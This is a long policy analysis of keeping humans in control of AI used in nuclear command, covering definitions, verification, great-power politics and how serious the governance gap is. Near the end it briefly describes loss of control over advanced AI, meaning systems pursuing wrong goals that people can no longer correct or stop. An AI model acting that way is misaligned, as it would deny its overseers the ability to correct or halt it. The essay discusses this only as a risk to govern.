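A military can run drills on its own crews without consulting other states. An international limit also needs wording that rival governments understand in the same way, and each government needs some reason to believe the others are complying. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reported in July 2026 that states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. At that time, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put human control into practice.

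### What governments mean by human control

Recent official statements describe the human role differently, and the differences could matter. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapon systems must be under human control. Responsibility alone is a weak test, because a leader can accept responsibility for a launch that a machine started. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, which leaves open what role machines may play.

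The United States told the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The wording is close to that of its 2022 policy but omits "all actions critical to". This may just be an abbreviation, but a lawyer could read the new sentence as requiring a person somewhere in the process rather than at each critical action.

Even specialists can read more into a short text than it says. Shanahan cites the Biden–Xi statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

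The term NC3 has no agreed definition either. Su and colleagues found that in China it refers mainly to the software used in command-and-control systems, whereas the US definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and directing forces. A treaty on "NC3 systems" might therefore cover an American radar but not a Chinese one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* handles this kind of problem by including separate lists written by its American and Chinese teams.

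### Two rules and four systems

A narrow rule might bar machines from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A broad rule might require people to control every step that informs or carries out a decision to launch. The Biden–Xi statement is close to the narrow rule and the 2022 joint pledge is close to the broad one, although the pledge covers only the steps that a government considers critical.

| System | What it does | Legal under the narrow rule? | Legal under the broad rule? |
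|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor filter | Removes signals it classifies as clutter before an officer sees them | Yes | Only if setting and monitoring the filter counts as control |
| Threat-assessment model | Estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way | Yes | Only if officers can check the estimate |
| Option-ranking tool | Puts strike plans in order of how well they meet the president's aims | Yes | Only if people can see and change the ranking |
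| Automatic relay | Sends the president's order to launch crews without an operator | Yes | Probably not, unless "control" includes designing and supervising the relay |

The narrow rule permits all four systems because the president still gives the order. It prohibits only a machine that launches weapons by itself, and governments could disagree even about which machines do that. A leader who had approved an automatic response in advance, as in the proposal for an American dead hand, could say that the computers were carrying out a human decision.

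The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop would not settle this argument, because it requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and a prepared strike plan already contains targets that somebody selected and authorised. Negotiators could fix this by requiring a person to decide on each launch after the event that prompts it.

The broad rule is hard to apply to the sensor filter. A radar can produce far more returns than a crew could review, so nobody can approve each one. A government might say that its engineers control the filter because they set its thresholds and can switch it off. A rival might object that officers cannot control a step whose results they never see. This objection is stronger if the filter uses machine learning, because its engineers may not know in advance which signals it will discard.

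With the threat-assessment model, the dispute would be about how much the officer has to do, from pressing a button to confirm the estimate to comparing it with satellite and radar data that the model has not processed. Past practice favours the stricter reading, because it included analysis that an officer who only confirms the estimate would not do. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes a description in which the people in the loop "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision.

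A tool that ranks options could steer the president's choice while leaving the president free to choose. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues instead that a president with only a few minutes could use such a tool to compare the military effects and civilian harm of different options more carefully than is possible today. Both could be right about the same tool. Under the broad rule, one state might claim that its planners control the ranking because they wrote the criteria, while another might ask whether the president can see the options at the bottom of the list, including doing nothing.

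Nuclear command has for decades used "automation but not autonomy", in the words of a study quoted in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, so the automatic relay may look harmless. But the narrow rule would also let a state connect the relay directly to the missiles, with no launch crews. The president would still have made the decision, but nobody would be left to notice a forged or mistaken order. Under the broad rule, governments would probably tolerate a relay that only picks the fastest route, but they might well disagree about one that can leave out a recipient or rewrite a message.

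### From a principle to a list of acts

*AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. For the four systems above, a safeguard could be an act that a particular person must perform. Officers would review samples of what the sensor filter had discarded. Two officers would compare each threat assessment with data that the model had not processed. The president would see every option that planners had approved, and launch crews would authenticate the order and turn the keys themselves.

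A rule like this would be longer and less stirring than "humans must remain in control", but a government would know whether it was complying. The rule would also allow all four systems.

The UN debate on autonomous weapons offers part of a definition. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, people should have enough information and be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks, change its mission, and interrupt it or shut it down. Most of these requirements also apply to warning and planning software, though nobody could interrupt a missile in flight.

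A limit would still be hard to draft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026. They observed that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them.

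Russia's complaint about undefined terms covers more than "human control". According to the Arms Control Association, it also opposes using "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements, and negotiators would need words like these to define a limit. Listing the acts people must perform might avoid some of this dispute, since "two officers compare the readings" contains none of the disputed terms.

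### Why inspectors can't count software

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warns that even if states agreed on rules for AI, the difficulty of verifying compliance might make a treaty infeasible. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that nuclear verification between rival states can be extremely intrusive, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or entirely remote, as with sensors that detect nuclear tests.

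In one of the more intrusive examples, American inspectors spent about two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked American products in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits these checks with sustaining a treaty without trust.

A trained model, by contrast, can fit on a portable drive, and nothing on the outside shows whether it advises officers or replaces them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests starting by tracking how much computing power each country's military AI projects use, since this can be measured. Tracking might reveal a very large training project, but it would help less with nuclear command, because a radar filter may need only modest hardware, and the amount of computing power used does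 not show whether a model is connected to a launch system.

Software also changes quickly. An inspector could expect a missile to be much the same a few months later, but a military could replace a model overnight or turn an advisory system into an automatic one by changing a setting.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The Help Net Security article lists what states might have to share for inspection, including a model's code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers set during training). These would help an attacker even more than the detailed reports discussed earlier, because they could show which signals a warning system ignores.

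Even full access to the software would not show whether officers control an assessment. That depends on whether they check the output carefully or simply accept it in a few minutes of a crisis, and the code is the same either way. This is a bigger obstacle to verifying the broad rule than to verifying the narrow one.

Cryptography could ease the secrecy problem. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is valid without revealing the data. A state might use them to prove that a secret warning model had passed a set of agreed tests. Its rival would still have to trust that the command centre was using the same model that had been tested.

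### What the substitutes could prove

A declaration proves only that a government was willing to make it, though it has some value because legislators, officials and defectors can later compare it with what they know. Governments may have reasons to overstate or understate their use of automation. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* relays a warning from Schwartz and Horowitz that a state might claim to have an automated launch system when it has none, because the uncertainty alone could make an opponent back down. A state that was bluffing in this way would not want anyone to confirm that people were in charge.

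Descriptions of procedure give outsiders more to check. India has published the structure of its nuclear command, including the separate councils that authorise nuclear use and provide advice. A government could add that two officers compare satellite and radar data before any warning goes to the leader. Foreign intelligence agencies could test that claim against exercises, intercepted messages and the accounts of former officers. They might expose a false description, but finding no contradiction would not prove the description true.

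Physical separation is the substitute closest to counting missiles, because an inspector could touch the equipment. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* lists several measures without naming the experts who proposed them. States could isolate launch systems from AI networks, as the firebreak proposals would. They could also let data reach command centres only through "data diodes", which pass information in one direction, and have human operators handle it there. Launching would also require two people with mechanical keys.

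An inspector could confirm that a particular diode works. Confirming that the launch system has no other connection would mean tracing every cable in a command centre, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. If a state did allow it, the inspection could show that an AI on the outside network had no way to send a launch order, but not how far officers relied on that AI's advice. It would therefore help verify the narrow rule but do little to verify the broad one.

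Separation also conflicts with current US plans. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon intends to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. It warns that misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could then contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. An agreement on separation would be easier to reach before that integration is finished.

A ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would also give inspectors something to examine. Scharre and Depp suggested an agreement on such vehicles in a 2024 War on the Rocks article. It would cover delivery systems, but not warning and command software.

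Demonstrations on test systems have a Cold War precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion at each, to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. The two governments ratified that limit in 1990. For AI, each side could build a dummy command system, feed it a false alarm and let the other watch how the crew responded. The observers would learn whether the safeguards can work and what the other government means by them. But a dummy system might differ from the real one in an important way, whereas the scientists in 1988 measured real nuclear explosions.

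Shared testing standards would prove less about a rival but could make both sides safer. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a testing regime specific to nuclear-related AI that would cover reliability, deliberate attempts to fool a system, and how well people and machines perform together. Governments could agree on how many simulated false alarms a crew must face and what share it must catch. A state that adopted a good test would benefit even if its rival never ran one. Su and colleagues point to earlier cooperation between nuclear-armed states on electronic locks as a model for joint work on AI risks.

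National audits could be the most thorough, but like those in Kimball's proposal, they would do little to reassure a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that 75 signatories from 21 countries want all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use.

Audit records would be more useful after an accident if the audited state gave its rival a digital fingerprint of the software and logs when the audit ended. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files. It reveals almost nothing about their contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. If the two governments later disagreed about an incident, the audited state could release the relevant files, and the rival could confirm that nobody had changed them since the audit. The files might have been false from the start, but the government would have had to plan the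 deception before it knew what it needed to hide.

### Whether an unverified promise is worth having

None of these methods could confirm that a state was following the broad rule, and the best evidence for the narrow one would require access that states are unlikely to grant. Any agreement in the next few years would depend heavily on promises that nobody can check. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the measures the United States and China announced in September include no way to verify or enforce them. It recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which are meant to improve communication and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

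That standard suits a hotline, which both governments can see working, but a state could break a promise of restraint in secret. Two earlier promises, both made without inspections, had very different results.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Without signing a treaty, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service within a few years. US officials later accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises, and outsiders still don't know exactly how many warheads it destroyed.

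The Soviet Union signed the legally binding Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and then built up a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

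The informal promise worked better than the treaty, so legal force does not explain the difference. Self-interest explains more of it. By 1991 the US military had little use for short-range weapons in Europe, where the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Germany had reunified. Soviet leaders, who had survived a coup attempt in August, wanted scattered warheads back under central control. But the Soviet military wanted to keep its biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too, although it had ended its own programme in 1969.

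During the 1991 cuts, each government could also watch some of the other's units give up their missiles, and could slow its own withdrawals if the other stopped. By contrast, a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

A promise that no machine will decide to launch resembles the 1991 cuts in the more important respect, because most leaders want to keep that power for themselves. A state that keeps the promise also loses little if a rival breaks it. If Russia secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would face a greater danger of accidental attack, but it would face the same danger if it had promised nothing. Its submarines could still retaliate. The promise is least likely to hold for a leader who fears being killed in a first strike, since that leader might see an automatic system as protection.

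A promise to limit AI in early warning looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Many officers think the technology would help them, violations would be very hard to detect, and each military could convince itself that the other was already cheating. Governments would need at least some checks, such as demonstrations and audit records, before they could sensibly rely on the promise.

They could make the narrow promise without waiting for those checks, provided their militaries did not plan as if someone had verified it. US commanders, for example, would still have to allow for a computer fault launching a Russian missile.

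## What keeps the nuclear powers from agreeing

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia did not promise at Shenzhen that only humans would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though such a promise would have required no inspections. Some of the obstacles concern AI, but most come from older disputes over arsenals, Taiwan, Ukraine and who may write rules about nuclear weapons.

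### After New START

When New START expired, no binding limit remained on US or Russian strategic weapons, a situation that Asia Times noted had not existed since the 1970s. The treaty never covered AI, so its loss did only political damage to efforts to regulate AI in nuclear command. US and Russian officials were supposed to meet twice a year in the treaty's commission, which would have been a natural place to raise AI. Russia called off a planned meeting in late 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, so the two governments had stopped meeting regularly well before the treaty ended.

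The expiry also changed what the United States asks for. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump has instead called for "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to Daily Sabah. Russia and the United States, which have negotiated with each other for decades, would then have to wait for China, which refuses to take part. *What Trump Can Get Out of the Trilateral Shenzhen Summit*, an opinion article published in The American Conservative before the summit, warned that insisting on China's participation could be a "poison pill" that stops progress on other nuclear issues.

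### China's smaller arsenal

In January 2026, Russia had about 5,420 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates quoted in AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*. The Russian and US totals include retired weapons.

Such a gap makes numerical limits nearly impossible, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) explained. Parity would be acceptable to Beijing but not to Washington. Proportional cuts would not help much. If both countries gave up 10% of their warheads today, the United States would lose about 500 and China 62, and the United States would still have eight times as many. China therefore insists that Washington and Moscow make substantial cuts first (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). US officials pay more attention to how fast the Chinese stockpile is growing.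 In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, called it "very much becoming a 2030 problem" (South China Morning Post, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026).

China also worries about "left-of-launch" attacks on its missiles, a strategy the United States has pursued for years, according to Jiang (2026). A country that has a small arsenal and fears such an attack has a strong reason to hide how its command system works.

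The difference in arsenal size is a poor reason to reject a rule on AI, because a leader can keep control of 620 warheads as easily as 5,000. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) proposes new approaches that deal with behaviour and are designed to include China. A promise about who decides on nuclear use would fit those approaches, since nobody would have to compare warhead totals.

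China has let other disputes determine whether it talks about nuclear weapons. In November 2023 US and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first nuclear arms control talks since the Obama administration. Patricia Lewis (2023), in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control*, expected them to concentrate on transparency and risk reduction, which suited China better than weapons numbers and inspections. No second round followed. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it was holding off on further talks, and that US arms sales to Taiwan had destroyed the political conditions for them. The United States is unlikely to stop those sales, so China could give the same reason again.

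The two governments also distrust each other's nuclear conduct. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors the test ban could not substantiate the charge. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) said that pressing the accusation too hard at the Beijing summit in May could end the talks early.

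### The AI race

At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*. He had given part of his reasoning in September, saying that he believed the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

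China takes the opposite position on international bodies. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025. The organisation opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members and soon had 37, including Russia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. The United States leads a separate group of 26 signatories, Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. Given this rivalry, US officials may see any worldwide AI rule, even one limited to nuclear weapons, as a gain for Beijing.

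Trump is more open to an agreement with Xi alone. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about their contents or when the governments would negotiate them.

Chinese officials have their own suspicions. At the 2024 AI talks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US controls on chip exports, according to four attendees cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". RSIS (2024) concluded after the talks that the two governments could not fully separate AI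 from the rest of their relationship.

Agreement has become harder to reach. *In Shenzhen, Trump treats deference to adversaries as peace* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that China acquired more than 1.5 million American chips through back channels, and that an alleged Chinese espionage campaign against the largest US chip maker became public days before the summit. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches would not slow either country's AI companies, but after the chip scandal, a US president would find it very hard to defend letting the other side examine military software.

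### Russia's freedom of action

There is less evidence on Russia's position. According to Fakti.bg, Russia was wary of formal limits because it was concerned about its military freedom of action, but this report relied on the same anonymous sources as the others before the summit. Russia's objections at the 2026 NPT conference and its vote against Resolution 80/23 are consistent with this account.

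Yet Russia says that people already play the decisive role in its nuclear forces, so a promise limited to the final decision should require little change. Moscow may be cautious because even a narrow promise would invite questions about Perimeter, or because it doesn't want to give away anything Washington wants while the two disagree about Ukraine. In January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected a US proposal to resume arms control talks, citing American support for Kyiv. China has cited Taiwan in much the same way.

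### Which officials would negotiate

The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI. The Straits Times observes that Washington has no single equivalent. The National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work.

A Chinese negotiator could therefore discuss AI and nuclear command as one subject, while an American counterpart might need several agencies to approve each statement. But if Beijing suspended arms control talks again, the Chinese officials who handle them might also stop discussing AI. This risk was smaller in 2024 because a Chinese official responsible for North America, not arms control, led the delegation to the AI talks in Switzerland.

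Different bureaucracies can slow an agreement but probably can't prevent one that the presidents want. They matter more when a summit is only weeks away.

### The countries left out

DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that the P5's talks were continuing. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no place in those talks because they are outside the NPT. If they were invited, Israel would have to admit that it has nuclear weapons, and many governments would object to any text that seemed to accept North Korea as a nuclear power.

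India also has to consider two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders want to keep control. But it also argues that India cannot risk "doctrinal rigidity" while other nuclear-armed states adopt AI. India would be reluctant to accept a limit that did not bind both neighbours, and Pakistan would look first at what India accepted.

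Countries without nuclear weapons want to help write the rules, but Russia would leave that mainly to the nuclear-armed states. Shenzhen added to these countries' worry about being excluded. 최 reported that Japan and some other middle powers feared the three largest nuclear powers would reshape the international order without them.

So far, the states that backed Resolution 80/23 and the nuclear powers have acted separately, with the nuclear powers making their own pledges. The two groups would have to cooperate to produce a universal rule that the nuclear powers observe.

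### Why the Shenzhen declaration left out AI

Officials reportedly chose AI in nuclear command as a subject because they expected to agree on it, but the declaration omits it. None of the three governments is known to have explained the omission.

Putin said afterwards that his conversation with Trump and Xi had touched on threats from AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in their separate meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for AI to remain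 under human control.

Bessent's version would go further than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is one official's summary, and Xinhua's wording is much more general. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

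Lack of preparation is the best-supported explanation for the omission. According to Fulco in *Trump, Xi, And Putin Make History, But No Breakthroughs*, Putin first suggested the summit in October. Nine days before the summit, Beijing and Washington were reportedly still arguing about the format. Chester Crocker, a State Department official under Ronald Reagan, told the Los Angeles Times that the Shenzhen summit could have been "a seminal moment" with a well-prepared agenda on strategic nuclear issues.

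Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations also blamed a lack of technical preparation, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. She was explaining why the leaders reused a 1985 sentence against nuclear war, not why they left out AI. A lack of preparation would have made any new wording harder to produce, but the officials could have copied a sentence on human control from the Biden–Xi statement.

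That makes an objection from one of the governments more plausible. Russia is the most obvious candidate, because AI and human control came up between Trump and Xi but are missing from the text that Putin also had to accept. This is an inference from two documents and some press reports, and the same evidence fits other explanations equally well. Trump attacked global AI regulation during the same visit, so his officials may not have wanted AI in a joint declaration. Or the United States and China may have preferred to keep the subject between themselves, since they had already scheduled a bilateral AI dialogue for November.

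ABC Color points out that the omission coincided with tighter US restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The timing alone doesn't show that the chip dispute caused the omission, and Trump and Xi were willing to discuss AI on the same day despite the restrictions.

Two other experts emphasise the difficulty of getting three governments to agree on a text. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Fulco that a joint statement all three could accept was not easy to negotiate and lacked detail as a result. Wang Wen of Renmin University in Beijing thought the meeting should look for "minimum consensus", since three governments cannot settle complicated disputes between two of them. Both points are sensible, but neither explains why the declaration included refined petroleum but not AI.

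The reports before the summit may also have exaggerated how important AI was on the agenda. Key4biz found that the available accounts of the three-way meeting were mostly about Ukraine, nuclear weapons, Iran and international security.

### What was different in 2024

Experts saw human control of nuclear weapons as an easy subject for agreement a year before Biden and Xi agreed on it. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on it (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023).

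In September 2024 China declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing would not commit to human control of nuclear decisions, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later Xi accepted a narrower version. Beijing has not publicly explained the change, though the narrower wording probably helped.

Other conditions were also easier than at Shenzhen. Only two governments had to agree, and the American side had been asking for more than a year. The United States gave up nothing, since a White House memorandum in October 2024 had already prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI powered nukes*). Both governments published their own accounts, so they did not have to negotiate a joint document. They also did not have to settle anything about Taiwan, chips or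 the size of China's arsenal. The arms control talks that China had suspended in July were still suspended when Xi made the commitment.

### What each obstacle blocks

The 2024 agreement shows that some of these obstacles block less than they seem to. The table distinguishes between an unverified promise, an agreement with verification, and a rule that includes every state. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

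| Obstacle | What it blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End of New START | Mainly a verified agreement | US and Russian officials have lost their regular inspections and meetings, but leaders can make a promise without them |
| China's smaller arsenal | Mainly a verified agreement | China fears exposing its command system; warhead totals don't affect who decides on a launch |
| Chinese suspension of talks | Detailed agreements while it lasts | Xi made the 2024 commitment during a suspension |
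| US opposition to global AI rules | An agreement that includes everyone | Trump is willing to discuss safeguards with Xi |
| US–China technology race | A verified agreement | Neither government wants to show the other its software |
| Russian reluctance | Possibly any agreement that includes Russia | Moscow has not joined even the narrow promise |
| Divided responsibility in Washington | Nothing by itself | It slows negotiations |
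| Four states outside the NPT | An agreement that includes everyone | The five recognised powers can act without them |
| Dispute over who writes the rules | An agreement that includes everyone | Nuclear-armed states can make promises to each other |

Verification faces the most obstacles, and removing one would leave the others in place. A new US–Russian treaty, for example, would restore inspections of missiles and bombers but would not persuade China to open a command centre to inspectors.

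Russian reluctance may be the only obstacle to the narrow promise among the three largest nuclear powers, and the evidence of that reluctance comes partly from anonymous sources. The United States and China could test it by asking Russia to sign a sentence based on what Russia has already told the NPT conference about its own forces. If Russia refused, the other two could still repeat their 2024 commitment and invite others to join later.

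Officials now have more time to prepare than they had before the summit. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would keep coordinating at the working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the leaders had not agreed to meet regularly in the same format, so the work may lack a deadline. If officials spend several months on nuclear risks and still cannot agree on a sentence about human control, lack of preparation will no longer be a good explanation.

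## Whether this is the gravest gap in AI governance

Officials who spend months on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons have less time for other AI dangers that also lack international rules. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on how serious this gap is compared with the others.

Many people call the gap serious, but few if any have argued that it is the gravest in AI governance. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article, comes closest by calling nuclear decisions "of greatest concern" among the military uses of AI, but this ranking leaves out civilian uses. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that AI in nuclear command raises some of the most consequential questions of the technological era, according to Global Issues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence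 in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026). Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, see a "dangerous oversight gap" because neither Washington nor Beijing discloses much about AI in NC3. An Irregular Warfare Center article describes a three-way arms race that "nobody is governing", but it is about military AI in general.

Some of the best-known advocates of a rule don't put nuclear command first. The full text of the Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls the AI race "equally dangerous" to the nuclear one. It also says governments should forbid fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it. In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons within about a year, according to UN News (2025). On nuclear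 weapons, he insisted only that humans must make the decisions.

A precise version of the claim would be that, of all the dangerous uses of AI without a binding international rule, AI in NC3 is the one where the missing rule matters most. Testing it means asking five questions:

- How bad is the worst outcome?
- How likely is AI to bring it about?
- Could anyone reverse it?
- How weak are the present rules?
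- How much would a new rule change?

The gravest gap could be the one with the worst possible outcome, the one with the greatest expected harm (deaths multiplied by their probability), or the one where a rule would prevent the most expected harm.

### The case for

The worst outcome is a large nuclear war. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how many people such wars would kill directly and how many would go hungry afterwards as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and harvests failed.

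| Scenario | Direct deaths | People without food two years later |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that international food trade stops, and they depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 small weapons and found far less soot at that height, with little effect on the climate. The largest scenario uses more weapons than the 3,100 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the two countries combined. But even without a famine, the direct deaths would exceed those of any war in history.

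A mistaken launch could well lead to a war of this size. A president who fires on warning believes a major attack is under way and so has reason to use many weapons. The other country would then retaliate against a real attack.

Nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, and the time to prevent one is short. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers, which expects hypersonic glide weapons that manoeuvre around sensors to cut this to under 10 minutes. Most other AI harms develop more slowly. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts weapons that could kill multitudes in half an hour with AI models whose harm comes later, when people misuse them.

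The danger is also easier to establish than many others. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists discussion in February 2026 described the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, but the risks of AI as uncertain and spread across military and civilian life. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay republished by Reader Supported News, says that a nuclear disaster "requires less imagination" than other AI scenarios because armed forces have arguably taken the first steps already.

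Finally, no binding text covers AI in NC3. *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT*, by LCNP, a group of lawyers who work on nuclear policy, warns that militaries are deploying AI capabilities faster than anyone can assure their safety.

### The case against

All of this shows how terrible a nuclear war would be, but not that AI in NC3 is likely to cause one. Critics of the claim focus on that likelihood.

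Leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep control. AI Frontiers adds that an elected leader who proposed handing the launch decision to a machine would probably lose office. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests would not reveal a secret project, but they are some of the better evidence available about Chinese priorities.

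Self-interest could occasionally favor automating nuclear threats, but the effect Schwartz and Horowitz measured in their British experiment was modest. According to Fakti.bg, the public was over 13% more likely to believe the automated threat, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia. Most participants did not change their position. An advantage of that size might tempt a reckless leader, but it seems small compared with the risk of an accidental war.

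Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is also a low priority at the Pentagon for now. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear policy generally ask why they should discuss AI when they have "a lot of other problems", such as delayed modernisation programmes and how many more weapons the United States needs. That could change quickly, and some work may be under way even while the priority is low.

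The larger nuclear danger may lie outside NC3. AI Frontiers identifies three ways AI already makes war more likely. First, governments that expect the leader in AI to win everything feel less secure as they race faster. Second, false images can mislead leaders, and both American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated pictures and spread them online. Third, AI-guided weapons shorten the time to respond. A rule on nuclear command would not address any of these.

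It also would not cover AI that tracks an enemy's mobile missile launchers, although Su and colleagues warn that such tracking could give a country a reason to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also considers the usual focus on command and control too narrow.

Launch postures may matter more than any software. If the United States stopped planning to launch on warning, a false alarm would be less dangerous whether an AI model or a faulty chip had caused it. A ban on AI in early warning would not prevent false alarms caused by faulty chips, and it could remove some protection. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better.

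### Three other gaps

Loss of control over advanced AI means that people can no longer correct or stop a system pursuing the wrong goal. In 2023 more than 350 executives and researchers, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

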